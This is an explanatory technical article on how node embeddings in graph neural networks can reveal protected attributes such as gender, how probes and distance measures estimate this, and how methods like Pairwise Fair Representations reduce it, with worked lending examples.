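# Making protected groups less separable in node embeddings: methods, fairness and the cost in accuracy

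## What does it mean for node embeddings to separate protected groups?

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In many machine-learning applications, the nodes stand for people and the edges for friendships, payments or similarities between records. A model that predicts something about each person from such a graph first turns every node into a vector of numbers, called a node embedding, and bases its predictions on that vector. Embeddings often carry information about gender, age or home region, even when nobody intended it. This is a problem for a lender or an employer who must not treat those groups differently. One family of methods makes the groups harder to tell apart in the embeddings, so that less information about group membership is available for later predictions.

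Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built a much-used test case from consumer credit, a graph of 1,000 clients of a German bank. Each client has 27 features, including gender, loan amount and other account details. For every pair of clients, they computed a similarity score, one divided by one plus the distance between the two feature vectors, and drew an edge if the score was at least 80% of the maximum. This gave 22,242 edges, or about 44 neighbours per client. An edge means only that two accounts are similar, and the clients need not know each other. The task is to predict whether a client is a good or bad credit risk. Gender is the protected attribute, the recorded characteristic that defines the groups.

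### From graph to embedding

Some methods learn embeddings from the edges alone. DeepWalk (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) takes many short random walks along the edges and treats each walk as a sentence whose words are nodes. Nodes that appear near the same other nodes in these walks then get similar vectors, much as related words do in a language model.

A graph neural network (GNN) uses the features as well. Each node starts with its own features as its vector, and the network then runs a few rounds of message passing. In round $k$, node $v$ collects the current vectors of its neighbours $N(v)$, condenses them into one, and merges the result with its own:

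$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

After two rounds a client's embedding reflects the neighbours and the neighbours' neighbours. The simplest version of a round is a plain average over the node and its $d_v$ neighbours:

$$h_v' = \frac{1}{d_v+1}\Big(h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

The graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN, uses a variant of this average. It weights each neighbour based on how many edges the node and the neighbour each have, and it applies learned weights to the features. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for the neighbour weights.

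### Six applicants

Suppose a lender has three female applicants, W1 to W3, and three male applicants, M1 to M3. The lender has deleted the gender column, leaving the loan amount in thousands of euros as the only feature. The edges come from the wider account history, so neighbours can differ in loan amount.

| Applicant | Neighbours | Loan amount | After one round of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
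| W1 | W2, W3 | 2 | 4.00 |
| W2 | W1, W3 | 7 | 4.00 |
| W3 | W1, W2, M1 | 3 | 4.25 |
| M1 | M2, M3, W3 | 5 | 5.25 |
| M2 | M1, M3 | 4 | 6.00 |
| M3 | M1, M2 | 9 | 6.00 |

Six of the seven edges join applicants of the same gender. This share, 0.86, is the graph's homophily with respect to gender. Before averaging, no single cut-off on the loan amount correctly sorts more than five of the six applicants by gender, because W2 asked for a larger loan than two of the men did. After one round of averaging, a cut-off at 5 correctly sorts all six.

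The means of the two groups have moved closer together, from 2.0 apart to 1.67, but the groups are separable because the spread within each has shrunk much more. The range falls from 5 to 0.25 among the women and from 5 to 0.75 among the men. Averaging therefore increases the distance between the groups relative to their spread, and a classifier depends on that ratio.

The effect needs homophily, the tendency of edges to connect people in the same group. If the same six people form a ring in the order W1, W3, M2, W2, M1, M3, only two of the six edges connect people of the same gender. One round of averaging then leaves the groups more mixed than before, and the best cut-off assigns four of the six people to the correct gender.

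Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, turned this into a theorem for random graphs with normally distributed features. They measured bias by an upper bound on the mutual information between group and embedding, a quantity that is zero exactly when one reveals nothing about the other. Averaging raises this bound whenever

$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2 \cdot \min\{\zeta_1,\zeta_2\} > 1$$

The factor by which averaging shrinks the distance between the group means is $\nu_1-\nu_2$, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are roughly the number of nodes that go into each average in the two groups. For two groups of equal size with 44 neighbours per node, the left side is about 18 at a homophily of 0.81, and the groups become easier to separate. At a homophily of 0.52, the left side is about 0.2 and the theorem no longer applies.

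Both homophily figures come from real test graphs. In *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, Merchant and Castillo (2023) measured gender homophily of 0.81 in the German credit graph and 0.52 in Penn94, a graph of Facebook friendships. The theorem fits the German graph only loosely because it assumes that edges depend only on group membership, while the German graph's edges come from the features.

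A homophily figure also needs a baseline. If 90% of the nodes belong to one group, about 82% of edges drawn at random would join nodes of the same group. In *FairWire*, Kose and Shen (2024) bound the distance between a group's mean embedding and the mean embedding of all other nodes. One term of the bound is zero exactly when the ratio of the group's same-group to cross-group edges is what group sizes alone would produce. They add that most real networks have considerably more same-group edges than cross-group ones.

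Homophily can vary within a graph, so a single graph-wide figure may not describe every neighbourhood. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) traced unfair treatment to neighbourhoods where one group dominates, and found that GNNs designed for homophilous graphs amplify biased features faster than those designed for mixed graphs. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) argues for examining homophily around each node as well as across the whole graph.

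### Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Group membership gets into the embeddings in two ways. The first is through the features. If women in the data ask for smaller loans on average, the loan amount is a proxy for gender, and it stays in the table after the gender column is removed. This happens in any dataset, with or without a graph.

Embeddings can also pick up group membership through the graph's edges, and Dai and Wang (2021) call the result linking bias in *Say No to the Discrimination*. An applicant whose own features reveal nothing may still have neighbours who are mostly women, and message passing carries that information into the applicant's embedding. DeepWalk, which doesn't use features, can leak group membership through the edges alone. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, start from the same observation that,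 with enough homophily, GNN embeddings encode the group even when the inputs leave it out.

The two routes interact. In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked how each feature's correlation with gender changed as features spread along the edges of the German credit graph. One feature had almost no correlation with gender at the start but became highly correlated after propagation. A lender who checked only the raw data for proxies would therefore have missed it. On a second credit graph, with age as the protected attribute, the correlations hardly changed, so propagation does not always have this effect.

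Whether features or edges reveal more about the protected attribute probably also depends on the data. In synthetic experiments for *MAPPING* (2024), a debiasing method for GNNs, biased features helped an attacker infer the protected attribute more than biased edges did. The result may well differ on a social network, where people choose their friends and the edges depend on more than the features.

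### Measuring unequal treatment

Separable embeddings make unequal treatment possible. To find out whether it occurs, we look at the predictions. Suppose the lender scores 100 men and 100 women, approves those it predicts to be good risks, and later learns who would have repaid.

| Men | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Bad risk | 12 | 18 | 30 |

| Women | Approved | Refused | Total |
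|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Bad risk | 7 | 33 | 40 |

The base rate of a group is the fraction whose true outcome is positive: 0.70 for the men and 0.60 for the women. The demographic parity gap compares approvals and ignores who would have repaid. With $\hat{y}$ for the prediction, $y$ for the true outcome and $s$ for the group, it is

$$\Delta_{DP} = \big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

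The lender approved 75 men and 55 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people who deserved approval. If $r_s$ is the share of creditworthy people in group $s$ whom the lender approves, the gap is

$$\Delta_{EO} = |r_0 - r_1|$$

Here 63 of 70 creditworthy men (90%) and 48 of 60 creditworthy women (80%) got a loan, a gap of 10 points. The two measures can give different results. A lender who made no mistakes would have an equal opportunity gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 10 points, because the share of applicants who are creditworthy differs between men and women.

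Many papers measure accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where the lender sets the cut-off, and it can be used for any two-way distinction, including the one between groups. If the loan amount is used as a score to pick out the men among the six applicants, its AUC is 0.78 before averaging and 1 afterwards.

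Dai and Wang used these measures to test what the edges contribute. Their largest graph, Pokec-z, comes from a Slovak social network. The protected attribute is the user's region, and the task is to predict the user's field of work. Of the graph's 882,765 edges, 842,961 connect users in the same region, a homophily of 0.95, compared with about 0.54 for random edges. A neural network that ignored the edges had a demographic parity gap of 3.8%. Adding DeepWalk embeddings to its features raised the gap to 6.9%, and a GCN had a gap of 9.9%. Using the edges also improved accuracy, from 65.3% without the graph to 70.2% with the GCN.

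The results were less clear on a small graph of basketball players, where homophily for nationality was 0.73. The GCN's parity gap was 7.9%, compared with 6.0% without edges, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. However, its equal opportunity gap was 17.8%, compared with 6.1% without edges.

### The case for making groups less separable

If the embeddings hold no information about the group, a predictor that works from the embeddings alone cannot treat the groups differently. Agarwal and colleagues give the argument in terms of mutual information, written $I$. The prediction is a function of the embedding $z$, and processing a variable cannot add information to it, so

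$$0 \le I(s;\hat{y}) \le I(s;z)$$

When the right-hand side is zero, the prediction is independent of the group and the demographic parity gap is zero. This holds for every predictor built on the embeddings, which is the main reason to work on the embeddings instead of on one model's outputs. This guarantee fails if the lender also gives the predictor other data that reveals the group.

Agarwal and colleagues call the property counterfactual fairness and define it by a flip test, in which changing a client's recorded gender while keeping everything else fixed should leave the embedding unchanged. This condition is weaker than the one the inequality requires. A model that never uses the gender column passes the flip test automatically, but the embeddings of the six applicants, computed without that column, still separate the groups perfectly.

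Independence does not close the equal opportunity gap either. Suppose the lender approves 65 men and 65 women and chooses as well as possible within each group. The parity gap is zero, but 65 of the 70 creditworthy men get a loan (93%), compared with all 60 creditworthy women. The other five loans to women go to applicants who will not repay.

Separability is how well the best classifier in a stated class can predict a node's protected group from its embedding alone. It is a matter of degree, because in practice embeddings keep some information about the group. Researchers estimate it by training new classifiers, called probes, on the frozen embeddings, or by measuring distances between the groups. The choice of class matters because a more flexible classifier may easily separate groups that a linear one cannot.

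Removing group information from embeddings may also remove useful signal. If the loan amount predicts both gender and repayment, a method that removes all information about gender from it also removes some of what the lender needs. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) points out that edges carry both task and group information, so correcting one disturbs the other. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to methods that drop edges or mask features, and proposes adding information from neighbours of the other group to cancel the bias. The minimum loss in accuracy depends partly on the groups' base rates. Where these differ, even a perfect predictor has a parity gap, and closing it reduces accuracy.

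Before training, a developer can change the data by transforming the features, rewiring the edges or steering the random walks. During training, they can alter the message passing or add a penalty or an adversary. An adversary is a second classifier that tries to predict the group, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. After training, they can subtract the directions that carry group information from the embeddings. Merchant and Castillo also test a correction at the end of the pipeline, which changes some refusals to approvals for members of the protected group. This can narrow the gaps between groups, but it doesn't make the embeddings any less separable.

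## How is separability measured, and what does a low score guarantee?

Developers usually check how much information about group membership remains in the embeddings by training a probe, a classifier that tries to predict the protected attribute from them. If the probe can predict it, the information is still there. A low score may mean that the information is gone, or that the probe was too weak to detect it.

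### Running a probe

Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, used a procedure that has since become common for graphs:

1. Freeze the embeddings, so that the encoder gets no further updates.
2. Split the nodes whose group is known into a training set and a test set. Bose and Hamilton trained on 90% of the users and tested on the rest.
3. Train a fresh classifier on the training nodes, with the embedding as input and the protected attribute as output.
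4. Score the classifier on the test nodes, and compare the result with what it could have achieved without looking at the embeddings.

A probe's score is harder to interpret when the groups differ in size. If 90% of the nodes belong to one group, a classifier that always names that group is right 90% of the time. Bose and Hamilton therefore compared their probes with a majority classifier as well as with random guessing. On MovieLens, a graph linking 6,040 users to the films they rated, a probe for age group scored 0.333 after the encoder had trained to hide age. Always naming the largest age group would have scored higher, at 0.367. Comparing the probe only with random guessing, which would have scored 0.141, would have suggested leakage.

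A probe can score below the majority rate even when the embeddings still reveal group membership, because it can misclassify members of the largest group while recognising members of the smaller ones. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of each group that the probe identifies correctly. With two groups, any classifier that ignores the embeddings has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the group sizes.

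Small test sets make all these scores noisy. With 100 test nodes, 50 from each group, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is about 0.05, so a measured 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. The test nodes are also not independent of the training nodes, because neighbouring nodes share much of the information that goes into their embeddings. The score therefore describes how well a probe can label the remaining nodes of the same graph, and the probe might do worse on a new graph.

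### The representation bias score

Many protected attributes have more than two values. Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, proposed a single score for such cases, called representation bias. For each group $s$, the probe's estimated probability of membership serves as a score for telling that group's nodes from all others, which gives one AUC per group. Representation bias is the average of these AUCs, weighted by group size:

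$$RB = \sum_{s} \frac{|V_s|}{|V|}\,\mathrm{AUC}_s$$

Here $V_s$ is the set of nodes in group $s$ and $V$ is the set of all nodes with a known group. The paper prints the weight as $1/|V_s|$, which contradicts its text and would not give an average. The ideal value is 0.5. With two groups, the score is the probe's AUC.

Small groups have little effect on the score because of the weighting. If a probe identified every member of a group that makes up 5% of the nodes, that group's own term would raise the score by only 0.025 above its ideal value. A developer worried about a small minority should check its AUC separately.

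*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) used the same score and treated lower values as better. Some of its results are far below the chance level of 0.5, such as 0.26 for a GCN on a graph of web pages with five groups. Reversing the ranking would turn an AUC of 0.26 into 0.74, so a score that low would not show that the groups are hard to separate. More likely, the calculation differed from the definition, which makes these values hard to interpret.

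### Why the adversary cannot be the judge

When a method trains against an adversary, the adversary's final accuracy can be a misleading measure of separability, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, and both groups were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%.

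After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0%, about chance, so the removal seemed complete. But a new probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, scored 56.0%. A probe scored 64.5% on an encoder trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed somewhat more than half of the probe's advantage over chance. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe scored 59.7%. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary again ended near 50%, while new probes scored between 57.3% and 63.1%.

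A likely reason is that the adversary is trained against an encoder that changes at every step. The encoder can get past the adversary's current weights by representing the information differently, without removing it. A probe is trained on fixed embeddings, for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg considered another explanation, that the encoder had removed the attributes only from the tweets it trained on, but probes could recover them from those tweets too, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%.

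Adversarial training can fail to hide the group even when the task allows it. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) built an artificial dataset in which flipping the sign of one group's features hides the group completely and leaves the label easy to predict. They ran adversarial training 100 times with different random seeds, and it rarely produced embeddings that hid the group.

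### Weak and strong probes

A fresh probe can also be too weak. Suppose each person's embedding is a single number. The men's values are 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, and the women's are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. A linear probe can only choose a cut-off, and no cut-off has a balanced accuracy above 0.51. But a probe that can detect whether the second decimal digit is even or odd identifies everyone correctly.

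Balunović and colleagues found failures almost as large on real data. They applied three methods that train against an adversary to the Adult census dataset, then tested the results with two sets of probes, one from the same class of networks as each method's adversary and one stronger. For one method, accuracy in predicting the protected attribute rose from 50.00% to 85.18% after only a simple preprocessing step. For another, it rose from 66.68% to 74.50%. For the third, from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), a network with one hidden layer of 8 neurons scored 72.05%, and a network with three layers of 200 neurons scored 84.58%.

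These were tables of people without edges, but different probes also give different results on graphs. Buyl and De Bie tested their embeddings on a co-authorship network of 3,980 computer scientists, with the continent of each author's employer as the protected attribute. Their method made logistic regression, a linear probe, less successful at predicting the continent, but a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, still separated the groups well.

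Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of probe on a gene network with 1,103 nodes and two groups. On the embeddings of an ordinary GCN, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.606, a random forest 0.649 and a small neural network 0.664. On the embeddings from one debiasing method, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.537, which is close to chance, but the neural network had 0.622. Using only the linear probe would have made the method look much more successful than it was.

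### Distances between the groups

Instead of training a probe, a developer can measure how far apart the two groups' embeddings lie. The four common distances have the same form. Each takes a class $F$ of functions of the embedding and finds the function whose average differs most between the groups:

$$D_F = \sup_{f \in F}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid s=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid s=1]\,\Big|$$

The distances differ only in the functions they allow, and this determines what they can miss.

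| Distance | Functions allowed | What a small value can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Linear functions with a weight vector of length 1 | Groups with the same average but a different spread or shape |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Smooth functions, as set by a kernel | Differences much finer than the kernel's width |
| Wasserstein | Functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance | Small shifts that a sharp yes-or-no rule can exploit |
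| Total variation | All yes-or-no rules | Nothing, but it is hard to estimate |

The difference of means is the easiest measure to compute and the least reliable. For the six loan applicants in the previous section, it fell after averaging even though the groups became easier to separate. It also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Dividing every vector by ten makes the difference of means ten times smaller, but a probe with weights ten times larger separates the groups just as well as before.

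Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities between pairs of nodes. A kernel $k$ gives each pair a similarity, which typically falls off with distance. Du, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Network Representation by Latent Structural Heterogeneity in Observational Data*, give the standard estimate. For $m$ embeddings $z_i$ from one group and $n$ embeddings $w_j$ from the other, it is

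$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(w_i,w_j)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,w_j)}{mn}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity across groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel apart from noise. Du and colleagues estimate this noise by pooling the two samples, then repeatedly shuffling them into two new ones and recomputing the statistic. They use the test to check whether the unfair subgroups they found could be due to chance, but it works for any two samples. Shuffled group labels can provide a baseline for a probe in the same way.

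MMD depends on the kernel. With a plain dot product, it reduces to the difference of means. A Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but in the example with alternating decimals, one of width 0.5 gives a value close to zero because it treats neighbouring values as almost identical.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For the alternating decimals it is 0.01, since every man can move up by that amount to a woman's value. For the six applicants it equals the difference in means, both before and after averaging. A small Wasserstein distance limits the gap in average scores for any predictor whose score changes slowly as the embedding changes. It does not limit the gap in approval rates in the same way, because the decision jumps at the cut-off. Balunović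 and colleagues likewise object that methods minimising this distance give a guarantee only against smooth adversaries, and that the best adversary is generally not smooth.

Total variation covers every yes-or-no rule, so it catches all these cases. For the alternating decimals it is 1, its maximum. But it is hard to measure from a sample of real-valued embeddings. Practically every node has a unique vector, so some rule always separates the sampled groups perfectly, even if both come from the same distribution. An estimate therefore needs either a model of each group's density or a classifier tested on new nodes, which is again a probe.

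### From separability to the parity gap

Total variation is important because it limits the demographic parity gap. Madras and colleagues proved this for any classifier built on the embeddings. A classifier $g$ that approves or refuses people on the basis of $z$ is one of the yes-or-no rules in the definition, and its parity gap is exactly the difference that the definition maximises. It follows that

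$$\Delta_{DP}(g)\le TV$$

A probe is also a yes-or-no rule. Suppose it guesses group 1 when $h(z)=1$ and group 0 otherwise. Its balanced accuracy is

$$BA(h)=\tfrac12\big[P(h=0\mid s=0)+P(h=1\mid s=1)\big]=\tfrac12\big[1+P(h=1\mid s=1)-P(h=1\mid s=0)\big]$$

The best possible probe makes the difference on the right as large as it can be, which is the total variation. Writing $BA^*$ for its balanced accuracy gives

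$$TV = 2\,BA^*-1 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_{DP}(g)\le 2\,BA^*-1$$

If the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy ($BA^*$) of 0.55, no classifier that uses only the embeddings can have a parity gap above 0.10. At 0.50 the gap must be zero, and at 0.75 it can be as large as 0.50. The AUC of the best possible score can replace $BA^*$ in this bound because it is never lower than $BA^*$.

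The bound can be exact, as in the previous section's example of a lender with base rates of 70% for men and 60% for women. If the embedding contained only the true outcome, the best probe would guess "man" for every good risk and "woman" for every bad one. It would be right about 70% of the men and 40% of the women, a balanced accuracy of 0.55. The bound would then allow a parity gap of at most 10 points, which is the gap produced by a lender who makes no mistakes.

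Any classifier with a parity gap can also serve as a probe, because its decisions can be used to guess a person's group. The lender in that example approved 75% of the men and 55% of the women, so guessing "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone refused has a balanced accuracy of 0.60. If a developer had reported 0.55 for the same embeddings and people, the lender's decisions would show that the developer had not found the best probe.

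The main weakness of probe results as a guarantee is that the bound requires the best possible probe, and a developer only has the ones they tried. Leaving sampling error aside, a balanced accuracy of 0.55 from a particular probe shows that some classifier on these embeddings has a parity gap of at least 0.10, but not that 0.10 is the largest gap possible. Training more probes can only raise this lower limit, so the highest score among several is more informative than their average, provided that the developer selects the best probe on one set of nodes and scores it on another.

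An upper limit on probe accuracy requires some control over the encoder. Balunović and colleagues use a separate invertible encoder for each group, so they can calculate the density of each group's embeddings exactly from the density of the inputs. They therefore know the best possible probe, which predicts whichever group has the higher density at a given point. On the Adult data, they calculated that no probe could be more than 61.12% accurate, and the strongest one they trained reached 59.56%. The 61.12% limit corresponds to a parity gap of at most 22 points.

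That calculation relies on estimates of the input densities, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. Even with known densities, their formula requires about 3,500 independent samples from each group to estimate the total variation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The German credit graph has 1,000 clients in total, and they are not independent samples because nodes influence each other's embeddings. The invertible encoder also has no direct counterpart in a GNN, because a GNN layer averages over neighbours and many different inputs give the same average.

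*FARE* (2022) takes a similar approach with a restricted type of encoder. It computes an upper limit on the parity gap that holds, with 95% confidence, for every classifier on the representation. In one example, the measured gap was 26.2% and the certified limit was 39.1%, so the guarantee is loose.

### What the bound leaves out

Like the guarantee based on mutual information, the bound no longer holds if the predictor also uses other information about the group. Buyl and De Bie warn that checking the embeddings is not enough for their own type of model, which predicts links between nodes by combining the embeddings with separate background knowledge about the graph. Its predictions can be unfair even if the embeddings contain no information about the group. A lender's decisions can also be unfair with such embeddings if the lender uses different cut-offs for men and women.

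A high probe score does not prove that predictions are unfair. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first measures creditworthiness and has the same distribution in both groups, and the second is the applicant's gender. A probe can predict gender perfectly from the second coordinate, so the total variation is 1. A lender who uses only the first coordinate still has a parity gap of zero. Separability limits how large the parity gap can be, but the actual gap depends on the predictor.

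The bound does not cover the equal opportunity gap, because creditworthy men and creditworthy women can have very different embeddings even if men and women overall have the same distribution. In an extreme case, half the men and half the women are creditworthy, and the embedding is a single digit: 1 for creditworthy men and for women who are not creditworthy, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each gender has a 1, so no probe can beat chance at predicting gender. But a lender who approves everyone with a 1 approves all the creditworthy men and none of the creditworthy women.

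Some of the literature overlooks this. Elazar and Goldberg include a proof that embeddings without any leakage guarantee equal true positive rates when outcomes and groups are balanced, and Balunović and colleagues write that the overall distance bounds equalized odds, which requires both true and false positive rates to match. The example above contradicts both claims. Madras and colleagues state the condition correctly, with a separate distance for each true outcome. For equal opportunity, it is enough to compare the groups among people with a positive outcome:

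$$\Delta_{EO}(g)\le TV\big(p(z\mid s=0,y=1),\;p(z\mid s=1,y=1)\big)$$

This means running the probe again on the creditworthy applicants alone, which requires knowing the true outcomes and leaves a smaller test set.

### Recent evidence of leakage from graphs

Privacy researchers study the same question, which they call attribute inference. They measure how well an outsider can infer something about a person that the data holder meant to keep private. In *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025) trained several types of GNN on a network of basketball players and on two samples of the Pokec social network, then used simple probes, such as logistic regression, to measure leakage from the embeddings.

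On Pokec, the models had to be fair with respect to region and keep gender private. Adversarial debiasing for region made little overall difference to how much gender leaked. Hiding one attribute therefore doesn't guarantee that another is hidden, so each needs its own probe. More accurate models also tended to leak more. Since the probes were simple, the true leakage may be higher than measured.

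*Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) studied leakage from the graph data themselves. When a graph's owner had masked several sensitive attributes before publication, an outsider could still infer them using a different graph in which those attributes were visible. The outsider needed no access to any model trained on the published graph. The inference still worked when the two graphs came from different distributions, and even when the owner had applied formal privacy protections. The experiments covered only homophilous graphs and did not test debiased embeddings, but they show that an outsider can train the equivalent of a probe without any group labels from the published graph. Keeping those labels secret therefore does not stop others from recovering the groups.

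## How do pairwise fair representations bring the groups together?

Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR) pulls together the vectors of people from different groups who deserve the same treatment, which makes the groups harder to separate. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum developed the method in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) for tabular data about people, with no edges between them. Merchant and Castillo later adapted it to graphs.

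The method starts from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. Applying it requires a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, which experts find very hard to write down. Lahoti and colleagues argue that it is much easier to judge whether two particular people are equally deserving. A recruiter may know, for example, that good researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than good researchers in machine learning. The recruiter would struggle to build that knowledge into a distance formula, but can easily link a programming-language researcher to a machine-learning researcher of the same standing.

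### Two graphs of similar people

PFR builds two graphs over the people in the training data. Both are separate from any network of friendships or payments between them.

The nearest-neighbour graph connects people with similar features. Person $i$ and person $j$ share an edge if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, leaving out the protected attribute. The edge's weight falls with the distance between their feature vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, at a rate set by a constant $t$:

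$$W^X_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{t}\Big)$$

The fairness graph connects people who deserve the same treatment. If experts can compare people directly, they link pairs they consider equally deserving, or everyone with the same rating. Such comparisons are less reliable when the groups differ a lot, because the experts may share a widespread prejudice. In that case, Lahoti and colleagues rank each group separately, divide each ranking into quantiles such as tenths, and link people from different groups who fall in the same quantile:

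$$W^F_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in different groups but the same quantile}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Of the six loan applicants from the first section, the women asked for 2, 3 and 7 thousand euros and the men for 4, 5 and 9 thousand. If we rank the applicants by loan amount within each group and use three quantiles, the fairness graph links 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 7 to 9. Each man asked for 2,000 euros more than the woman he is linked to, so treating linked people as equals amounts to correcting for the difference between the group averages.

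### The objective and its solution

PFR gives each person $i$ a new vector $z_i$. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$, it solves

$$\min_Z\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}W^X_{ij}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{i,j}W^F_{ij}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Z^\top Z=I$$

Each edge adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the two people it joins. The fairness weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the fairness graph counts relative to the nearest-neighbour graph.

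Without the constraint, putting everyone at the same point would minimize the objective. The constraint, called orthonormality, requires each column of $Z$ to have length 1 and to be at right angles to the other columns. Each column holds one coordinate of everyone's embedding, so no coordinate can shrink to zero or duplicate another.

The problem has an exact solution. For a graph with weights $W$, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight, and let $L=D-W$, a matrix known as the graph Laplacian. Expanding the squared distances and collecting terms gives

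$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2=2\,\mathrm{Tr}(Z^\top L Z)$$

The objective therefore depends on a single matrix, $L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)L^X+\alpha L^F$, and the best columns for $Z$ are the eigenvectors of $L_\alpha$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $L_\alpha v=\lambda v$. If $v$ has length 1, its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount it adds to the objective as a column of $Z$, counting each edge once.

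One eigenvector always has zero loss because it gives everyone the same value. It carries no information, so the examples below leave it out. Apart from ties, the solution does not depend on a random starting point, which is an advantage over the adversarial training described in the previous section.

### Four people

Suppose a1 and a2 belong to one group and b1 and b2 to the other, with a1 and b1 ranked first in their groups. The feature edges are a1–a2 and b1–b2, the fairness edges are a1–b1 and a2–b2, and every edge has weight 1. The combined matrix has four eigenvectors:

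| Eigenvector | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0$ |
| Group | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | $2\alpha$ |
| Rank | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | $2(1-\alpha)$ |
| Mixed | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | $2$ |

The group vector gives both members of a group the same value, so the feature edges add nothing to the objective. Its values differ by 1 across each of the two fairness edges, which add $\alpha$ each and $2\alpha$ in total. With the rank vector, the fairness edges add nothing and each feature edge adds $1-\alpha$.

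A one-dimensional embedding uses whichever vector has the lower objective value. Below $\alpha=1/2$, it encodes only the group, and a probe identifies everyone's group correctly. Above $1/2$, it encodes only the rank, and no probe can beat chance. At exactly $1/2$, the two vectors and any blend of them have the same objective value.

The effect on accuracy depends on the label. If the label follows rank, so that a1 and b1 are the good risks, a classifier on the embedding gets 50% right below the switch and 100% above it. Hiding the group therefore improves accuracy and leaves a demographic parity gap of zero. If the label follows group, so that a1 and a2 are the good risks, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% at the switch. PFR never uses the labels, so it changes the embedding in the same way in both cases.

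Adding a second dimension to the embedding removes the protection. For any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the group and rank vectors have the two lowest objective values after the constant vector, so a two-dimensional embedding contains both, and a probe can again identify every group. The constraint fixes the length of both coordinates, so the group coordinate is no smaller than the rank coordinate. In larger datasets, too, raising $\alpha$ keeps a group coordinate out of the embedding only if enough other coordinates come to have lower objective values and fill the available dimensions. A developer therefore has to choose the number of dimensions together with $\alpha$, and run a probe on the result.

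The switch happens at $1/2$ only because the two graphs have equal total weight. If each fairness edge had weight 5, the group vector's objective value would be $10\alpha$ and the switch would happen at $\alpha=1/6$. Such imbalances are likely in practice. With 1,000 people in two equal groups and ten quantiles, each person has 50 fairness edges. A nearest-neighbour graph with $k=10$ has between 10 and 20 edges per person on average if few distances are tied, all with weights of at most 1. A value of $\alpha$ that works for one dataset may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

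### The restriction to linear maps

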